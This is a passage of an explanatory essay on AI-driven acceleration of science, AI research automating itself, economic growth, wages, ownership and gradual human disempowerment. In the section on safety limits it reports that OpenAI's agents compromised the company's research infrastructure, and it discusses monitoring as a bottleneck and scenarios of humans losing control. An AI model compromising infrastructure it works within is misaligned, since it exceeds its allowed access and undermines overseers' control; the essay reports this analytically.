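MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields will speed up unevenly, but argue that overall progress is an average. They think mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could provide a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. Jones thinks the slow fields matter more, because the economy has bottlenecks too. Someone with a cheaper computer still needs housing and medical care. The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress, and a patient with lung disease would reasonably care far more about one field than about the average.

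### The skeptics' case

Mukunda's main objection is that intelligence is only as useful as the feedback it gets. AI has done best at coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where data are plentiful and it quickly becomes clear whether an answer is right. Cancer researchers have to wait years to see how living bodies respond. He expects the value of intelligence to fall as AI uses up the problems with fast feedback.

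He also uses the atomic bomb as an example. The laboratory at Los Alamos, with its famous physicists, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. The example shows that discoveries need factories, but an input's cost is a poor measure of its importance, and the plants would have been useless without the scientists' ideas.

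Another of Mukunda's examples partly supports the other side. The Wright brothers beat Samuel Langley to powered flight, although he had government money and a much stronger engine. They won through insight and wind-tunnel tests of up to 200 wing shapes. Experiments were essential, but the brothers were clever enough to find a cheap way to run many of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about AI. They argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the best ones and analyzing the results. AI could also replace some experiments with simulations, and its owners would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and eventually robots to staff them. They estimate that AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, did in one year what would have taken laboratories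 80 years. Jones draws nearly the opposite lesson from AlphaFold, arguing that it radically improved one important task but hasn't made drug design as a whole much faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry in *Could AI slow science?* that AI may even slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by most measures progress stayed level or slowed. They doubt that this is simply because the easy discoveries are gone, since new fields such as genetics and computer science keep opening up. They suspect that the flood of papers is part of the problem, because scientists can read only so much, so they stick to famous work and overlook unusual ideas. If they are right, making papers faster to write would not speed up science, just as adding lanes to a highway does not clear a traffic jam caused by a toll booth.

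They also expect AI to add errors. Before chatbots became common, mistakes in using machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Accurate predictions can also keep scientists from abandoning a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe could predict the planets' movements very well by adding more and more small circles to their orbits.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, $\lambda$ could be close to zero for the way people do science today, or even negative. Their argument is less convincing for powerful AI, which could read every paper in a field and rerun much of the analysis. It is less clear whether powerful AI would also choose better questions, since current models do badly at research judgment.

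### What researchers have measured so far

Evidence on how AI has changed science outside AI research is thin, and it mostly concerns AI as a tool for human scientists. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2026 paper in Nature by Hao and colleagues, who found that AI tools increase the impact of individual scientists while science as a whole narrows its focus. Narayanan and Kapoor feared something similar. More scientists working on the same topics means a lower $\lambda$ in the research equation.

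Ryu's *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* discusses a study that found AlphaFold had strong effects on research productivity. Ryu argues that slow laboratory tests and clinical trials still limit how much knowledge is produced in the end. The same pattern holds for the drug rentosertib.

Amodei could fairly reply that none of this tests his forecast, which is about a "virtual biologist" that does everything human biologists do, not a tool that analyzes data. Nobody has yet used such a system on a large scale. Even if somebody did so tomorrow, its effect on patients would take years to show up.

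## AI systems doing research on AI

AI systems that do research on AI improve their own research workforce. If they find a way to run a model on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many instances, and all of them can look for the next improvement. If they make the model more capable instead, each instance gets more done. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes the end point as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. This is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, and it is the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion". Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

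A feedback loop like this doesn't necessarily escalate. A microphone near a loudspeaker howls only if the sound gets louder each time it goes around, and the sound dies out if it gets quieter each time.

### When the loop speeds up

The research equation from the discussion of science, $g_A = cL^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, also works for AI software. Let $A$ be the amount of work that a fixed set of chips can do with the best available software. Suppose that AI does all the research and nobody adds chips. Research effort $L$ then grows in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate of software varies as

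$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of $A$ doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by $2^{\lambda}$. Each doubling also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the pace by $2^{\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda > \beta$ and slows down if $\lambda < \beta$.

The table shows what happens if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.75$ | $\beta = 1$ |
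|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.0 months | 6 months | 7.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 6 months | 29 months |
| All ten doublings (a 1,024-fold improvement) | 31 months | 60 months | 148 months |

Taken literally, the first column leads to infinitely good software after about 38 months. That can't happen, because there is a limit to how much work any program can get out of a given chip, so $\beta$ has to rise eventually. Even the last column shows a large improvement, a thousandfold in 12 years, and a real company would also be buying more chips.

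The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is roughly the number of times software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that it is probably above 1. Davidson's later modeling that year used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, a ratio of 1.2 means that each doubling takes about 8% less time than the one before. At 3.6 it takes 31% less, and at 0.4 it takes more than twice as long, so progress from the loop quickly slows.

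That range includes nearly every possible outcome, and the evidence for narrowing it is poor. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realize. They think experiments would now help more than further argument.

### Can researchers replace chips?

AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens. This takes compute, which the equation above leaves out. If every good idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers on the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them, like the biologists waiting for cells to grow.

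Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Suppose researchers and compute start out equally important, and the number of researchers then grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the total research input can rise by a factor of at most

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

This limit is 2 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, 16 if it is 0.8, and 512 if it is 0.9. If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, there is no limit. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ well, and small differences in it determine whether a huge AI workforce at most doubles the pace of AI research or speeds it up hundreds of times.

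In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers could replace compute quite easily. In the other, which took into account that experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, extra researchers added almost nothing without extra compute. The answer therefore depends mainly on whether discoveries made on small models carry over to the largest ones. If they do, a fixed set of chips can test many ideas.

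Davidson argued the same year that a shortage of compute would probably not stop the process early on. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. A very large and skilled workforce could also choose its experiments better, catch bugs before a run and stop failing runs sooner. These are good reasons to expect some substitution of labor for compute, but they don't show how much.

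OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of agents, offers some evidence of how scarce compute is. In August, OpenAI imposed security restrictions on research with its new Astra model. Over the next week, the chip capacity used for Astra-class models in the studied experiments fell by 59.2%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. That fits a shortage of compute, although it doesn't show how much faster research would go with more researchers and the same chips.

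### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the people's total working time. The median researcher used more than \$600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than \$7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

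The 3.1 figure counts how long agents run, not how much research they produce. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, with many of those hours overlapping. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistakenly took it to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that people work.

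The earlier conversion from METR's software tasks gives a rough estimate of the output. An instance writing 35 tokens a second produces about a million tokens in eight hours, and GPT-5 used between 0.8 and 8 million to do a human workday's worth of work. At that rate, 3.1 agent-workdays equal roughly 0.4 to 3.9 human workdays. Newer models may well get more done per token, but an agent can also spend hours waiting for an experiment to finish.

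OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August. In January they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure, but they have since taken on much more technical help and monitoring of experiments. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of their use.

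Success rates rose too, according to an automated classifier that OpenAI applied to tasks with a known outcome. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks might have failed without it, so the success rate may overstate what the agents could do alone.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also says that researchers are running more experiments than ever, but that this may be partly because they have much more compute.

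### How much faster Anthropic improves its models

None of OpenAI's figures directly measure progress. METR tried to measure it at Anthropic and published the results on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

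Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR wouldn't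 be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

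The result surprised some people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz explains that outsiders could have missed the speedup because the scores of public models alone could be read as steady progress with a single jump when Mythos was released. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

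Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion.

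The redactions are especially unfortunate for the dispute about compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be important evidence against the view that experiments will soon hold up progress, but readers cannot check the finding for themselves.

### Anthropic's policy threshold

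Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is the cause.

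Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read in private was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

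In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold for automated R&D. This was METR's second such disagreement with Anthropic. It had accepted the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

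In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company could meet it before the pace has doubled, because expected progress counts as well as observed progress.

The company does not concede in the filing that AI has already doubled its pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that progress has already crossed the threshold. Her reading seems reasonable, but METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold is about overall capabilities. Because the central estimate is so close to 2 and the range around it is so wide, the exact date of the crossing is not very informative.

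### Eight times the code

Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Research hasn't become eight times faster, because researchers also think, read, talk to each other and run experiments. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate the actual speedup. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree.

Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that research output is the square root of the product of code and all other work. Eight times as much code would then make a researcher $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as productive, even if AI helped with nothing else.

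Kwa found that this estimate of the overall gain hardly changes if code is somewhat easier or harder to substitute for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more of their time coding, so part of the extra code comes from extra hours and AI must have sped up coding by less. If it is a poor substitute, they spend less of their time coding, so AI must have sped it up enormously to produce that much code.

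The data even seem to rule out a strict bottleneck, in which each idea needs a fixed amount of code. Under such a bottleneck, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their time on ideas, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

This depends on the new code being as useful as the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which makes researchers about 2.1 times as productive. If half of that code is also barely worth having, they are only 1.5 times as productive. A marginal test or dashboard can easily be worth writing when an agent does it in two minutes, but it won't add much to research.

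Kwa also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but they may not. The programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used much weaker models, but lines of code are still tempting to maximize because they are easy to count.

Faster researchers don't speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because compute matters too. In one rough formula, the speedup in progress is the gain in researchers' productivity raised to the power of 0.55. A 2.8-fold gain makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, a 1.5-fold gain makes it 1.25 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain. These results are roughly similar to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is mildly reassuring about both, though each relies on enough uncertain assumptions that they could agree by chance.

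### What agents achieve alone

AI agents do better research on their own when a computer can check the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several checkable tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, such as improving the training of small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones. But much AI research has no fixed score to improve, and it requires choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question and recognizing when an approach has failed.

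Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research of this kind. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 of tokens and additional chips to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

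They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone very well. With only a little logistical help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven project members who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' initial ideas were also good, and resembled the authors' early approaches. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed, which the reviewer called a huge leap.

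AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems while the agents were working. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. They also finished with more than half of their token budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but this agent used up its \$3,000 budget in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

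Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The papers, which exceeded the conference's page limit, seem to have been bad enough that none of this changed the verdict.

A more serious limitation is that Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Fable 5. They note that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, but Anthropic's own staff may have access to versions without those limits.

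### Why these findings don't contradict each other

In a hypothetical ten-week research project, a person spends four weeks deciding what to try, interpreting results and changing course, and six weeks writing code, fixing it and running experiments. If agents cut the six weeks to one, the project takes five weeks and research goes twice as fast. If the agents had to do the whole project, they would do the engineering quickly but the judgment badly, and the result might be worthless.

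OpenAI's researchers delegate a lot of work to AI but very little high-level planning, and they often step in. At Anthropic, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, though employees described "signs of life". Kirgis and colleagues removed the human judgment and found how much the results had depended on it.

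METR's measure also favors work that AI does well. It is based on tests with clear answers, and developers can improve scores on such tests through many small, well-defined changes, each of which an agent can test. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development works this way. If most of it does, agents might speed up progress a lot without first becoming good at open-ended research.

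Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the ten-week project, though, even perfect engineering agents could only make research 2.5 times as fast, because the four weeks of judgment would remain. The feedback equation assumes that research effort grows in proportion to software quality, which isn't true while people still do an essential part of the work. If the pace of research doubles once, that is therefore weak evidence that it will double again.

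It would follow more easily if AI judgment improved, and developers may have a way to train it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers in the agents' own review process never recommended accepting the drafts. If these reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could reward agents for work the reviewers approve of, much as they now reward correct proofs. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

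Safety could also limit the pace. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in July after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that he expects progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", as Kahn reports. If so, people would still set the pace after AI had taken over the research, because they would have to monitor it.

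## Economic output, wages and ownership

AI research can speed itself up because better software enlarges the AI workforce that produces it. Some economists think the whole economy could grow in a similar way once AI can replace workers. Production requires labor and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). An economy can turn part of its output into more capital, but the population grows slowly however rich people get, so labor limits growth. Epoch AI points out that the human population can't double every year, while companies have been roughly doubling the number of AI chips each year. If AI could fully replace workers, the labor force and the economy could both grow many times faster than any human population.

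Researchers often define "explosive" growth as at least 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles every 2.6 years. At 2%, a normal rate for a rich country, doubling takes 35 years. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might bring annual growth of 10% to 20%, which would double output every four to seven years.

More output could come with lower wages, or with ownership concentrated in a few hands, but it could also come without either.

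### The case for explosive growth

The simplest argument doesn't even need new inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, imagine an economy that saves a fraction $s$ of its output. It spends these savings on ordinary capital and on AI workers, each as productive as an average American worker and costing $c$ dollars in chips and electricity. Rearranging their condition for 30% growth gives a yearly growth rate of about

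$$g = 0.3\,s\left(\frac{150{,}000}{c}\right)^{0.7}$$

An economy that saves 20% of its output grows by 30% a year if an AI worker costs \$15,000, but by 6% if an AI worker costs \$150,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the \$15,000 from 2023 chip prices and a guess that a brain does $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the brain does ten times as many, the cost is \$150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But they also expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, which would make up for a tenfold error in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which AI workers would need for physical jobs.

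An economy that doubles its workers and machines can produce twice as much with the methods it already has. It also has twice as many researchers, which Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, from evidence that ideas get harder to find, eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Output therefore grows 2.5-fold when inputs only double, which economists call *increasing returns to scale*. For much of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. This process stopped around 1900, when higher incomes no longer led people to have more children. AI workers could restart it, because an economy can build more of them whenever it has more to spend.

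AI has a further source of increasing returns, which Epoch AI calls "train once, deploy many". Suppose a developer uses $10^{26}$ operations to train a model and another $10^{26}$ to run it. Doubling the compute for running it lets the developer run twice as many copies, which produce twice as much. Doubling the training compute as well gives a better model, which produces roughly twice as much per operation. Doubling both therefore yields roughly four times the output.

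In general, if $T$ is training compute and $I$ is inference compute, output is proportional to $I\,T^{c}$, where $c$ measures how well training can substitute for inference. Epoch's earlier work suggests that $c$ is about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute would then quadruple output, but if $c$ were 0.5, output would rise only 2.8-fold. The relationship holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, because at some point extra training stops making a model more efficient. Epoch also assumes stable prices, but four times as many AI-written reports would probably not sell for four times as much.

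### One free task and one scarce one

The main objection is that AI may make some work almost free while other work stays scarce. Suppose an economy builds only houses, and each house takes one day of design and one day of construction. A hundred workers, half of them designers, finish 50 houses a day. Even if AI then makes design free and instant, output at most doubles to 100 houses a day, and only if the designers can become builders. If they can't, output stays at 50 and the designers have nothing to do.

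Real economies are less rigid, since a builder with unlimited free designs could pick ones that are quicker to build. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures this flexibility, as it did for researchers and compute. It is 0 in the house example. If tasks that account for a share $x$ of the economy become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

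This formula comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists. (Charles Jones is not the Benjamin Jones who modeled bottlenecks in research.) Erdil and Besiroglu do a similar calculation, but let the workers and machines that did the free tasks move to the remaining ones, which multiplies the gain by a further $1/(1-x)$.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Nothing moves, $\sigma=0.3$ | Nothing moves, $\sigma=0.5$ | Everything moves, $\sigma=0.3$ | Everything moves, $\sigma=0.5$ |
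|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 27 | 100 |

The middle row is closest to Amodei's country of geniuses, because Jones and Tonetti count anything a remote worker could do as cognitive work. With their preferred $\sigma$ of 0.3, making all of that work free raises output by less than a fifth. That seems too pessimistic, since millions of former office workers would presumably do something else. But even if they all moved smoothly into other jobs, output would slightly less than double. Over ten years, that would add about 6 percentage points to annual growth, which is enormous by normal standards but far from explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu's own example, in the bottom right cell, is a hundredfold gain, and it assumes that AI also does most physical work.

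These are one-time gains. Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread, with AI helping to produce the ideas that automate further tasks. If machines keep improving at the pace they have in American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, at which point the model breaks down, unless people always have to do some essential task. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call "heroic".

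Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks matter but doubt that they will limit growth for long. They note that built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, so capital can accumulate quickly. They think governments could delay AI but would struggle to keep delaying something so valuable. When Britain banned exports of its new industrial machines in the late 18th century, smugglers took them abroad. Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at only about even.

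The two sides disagree more about timing than about theory. In both models, the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because automating them removes the last bottleneck. Growth explodes if AI and robots can eventually do everything, but not if a few essential jobs always need a person. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such jobs include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its author expects automation to come much sooner than Jones does. There isn't much evidence on how long the last few percent of tasks will take to automate.

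Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. For example, somebody could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system.

### What would happen to wages

Higher output doesn't guarantee higher pay. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do every job and compute keeps growing. He is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, a worker eventually earns at most what it would cost to have AI do the same work. That cost stays above zero because the compute has other uses.

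Suppose each of 100 workers does as much as one unit of compute, and that this work is worth \$50,000 a year. With 100 units of compute, the economy produces \$10 million a year and the workers get half. With 9,900 units, it produces \$500 million. The workers still get \$5 million, but that is now only 1% of the total, and the owners of the compute get the rest.

Restrepo argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earn more in the economy with AI, they must be at least as productive there. The argument applies to total wages, not to each worker's, so an accountant's pay could collapse while a plumber's rises.

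It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how wages could fall below subsistence if AI workers multiply faster than factories and infrastructure. In a standard model where labor gets 70% of income, multiplying the labor force by 100 while capital stays the same raises output 25-fold but cuts the wage by 75%, because the new workers share the same machines and each adds little. If capital then grows a hundredfold, wages return to their old level. Wages therefore depend largely on how quickly AI workers can build the equipment they need, and a workforce without robots might be slow at that.

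The transition may be harder on workers than the end state. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects AI to take over tasks gradually as running it becomes worthwhile, which gives workers time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful, a company can automate a job as soon as someone works out how, and wages can drop suddenly. For now, the shortage of chips should make the change smoother.

Amodei is more worried than Restrepo about jobs. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He doubts that workers will adapt as they did when machines took over farming. Some 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and their descendants found other work. A farmhand could move to a factory, but somebody who loses an entry-level job in finance would find AI doing similar work in law and consulting. Developers also quickly train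 new models to fix the weaknesses of old ones, so jobs that depend on those weaknesses may not last.

He doesn't think comparative advantage will solve the problem. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But if an AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, dealing with that person may be more trouble than the trade is worth. Restrepo would presumably reply that people would still earn a wage, even if it were low, but they need to earn enough to live on.

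### Who would own the AI workforce

A developer owns its model's weights but often rents the chips that run it from a cloud company or even a competitor. Chipmakers, power companies and owners of suitable land also take a share of the income, and whoever supplies the scarcest input will probably earn the most. If several developers sell equally good models, competition should pass much of the gain on to customers as lower prices. Ordinary people could also own stock in these companies through pension funds or a public fund, so the profits from a large AI workforce don't have to go to only a few people.

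Amodei still thinks huge fortunes are likely. He imagines that AI companies, chipmakers and the businesses built on them could earn about \$3 trillion a year and be worth about \$30 trillion, giving some people fortunes in the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of US output in his day, equivalent to roughly \$600 billion now. Elon Musk had about \$700 billion in January 2026, before most of AI's economic effects. Amodei wants higher taxes on the winners, perhaps on AI companies in particular. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing the income from it.

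Whether governments would do this depends partly on whether they still need their citizens. Employers now need staff, and governments need people who work and pay taxes, so a strike or a tax revolt is a serious threat. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a country run on AI labor to an oil state, which can fund itself from oil and has less reason to look after its people. It therefore proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to do so. It overstates the parallel by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is a counterexample that supports acting early, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and saved much of the money in a public fund.

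### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI seizing power or any sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't function without people's work, thought and consent. If AI becomes the better and cheaper choice for one role after another, a company that keeps human managers will lose business to one that doesn't, and a ministry that ignores AI advice will make worse decisions than its rivals. Each step will make sense to whoever takes it. But as people earn a smaller share of income, they will have less say over what companies produce. As governments rely less on people's work and taxes, officials will have less reason to listen to them. Meanwhile, AI-made news and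 entertainment will shape what people want. Losing influence in one area will make it harder to defend the others, until people can no longer reverse the process.

One reply, made in *How to Count AIs* (2026), is that people could still elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. This is a strong point as long as elections decide who runs the government. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens to elections when voters have no other leverage. There is little historical evidence on this, because every modern state has needed its population.

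People can rely on AI without losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. They would be permanently disempowered only if they lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. A passenger depends completely on the pilot, but airlines and regulators can still ground the plane. Honest AI advisers would also help, because voters could ask them where things were heading.

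Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument describes a society moving toward catastrophe with little resistance. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies also have strikes, protest movements and new laws. He thinks fear of AI could cause major conflict before AI is advanced enough to displace most people. But such resistance wouldn't reliably succeed, and workers who are easy to replace have less leverage when they strike.

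A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that society's concern for people depends on their labor, but thinks it more likely that power ends up with a small group of humans, or with plainly misaligned AI, than that everyone gradually loses it. This seems right about the early stages. Somebody owns the chips throughout the process, and those owners would also have to give up control before all of humanity was disempowered.

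### What the data show so far

AI already affects growth figures, but partly because companies are building so much for it. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI data centers accounted for a substantial part of US economic growth. Building a data center adds to output even if the AI inside never does useful work. Productivity is a better measure of how useful AI is, and economists disagree about how much AI will raise it. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts from 2024 for the decade ahead. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his empirical choices, estimated 0.7 points.

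Labor's share of income has fallen, which is the direction Restrepo's model predicts, but the decline started well before modern AI. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of income in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. A smaller labor share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. If it falls from 58% to 57%, growth of less than 2% in total income is enough to keep total pay from falling.

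There is less evidence on jobs. In January 2026, Amodei thought AI was probably not displacing workers yet. Customer service may be one of the first occupations to show an effect, because companies already use AI widely for it. But Amodei notes that government statistics lack detailed, current figures on which companies and industries are adopting AI. Layoff counts would be a poor substitute, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the counts leave out graduates who were never hired, the group Amodei worries about most.

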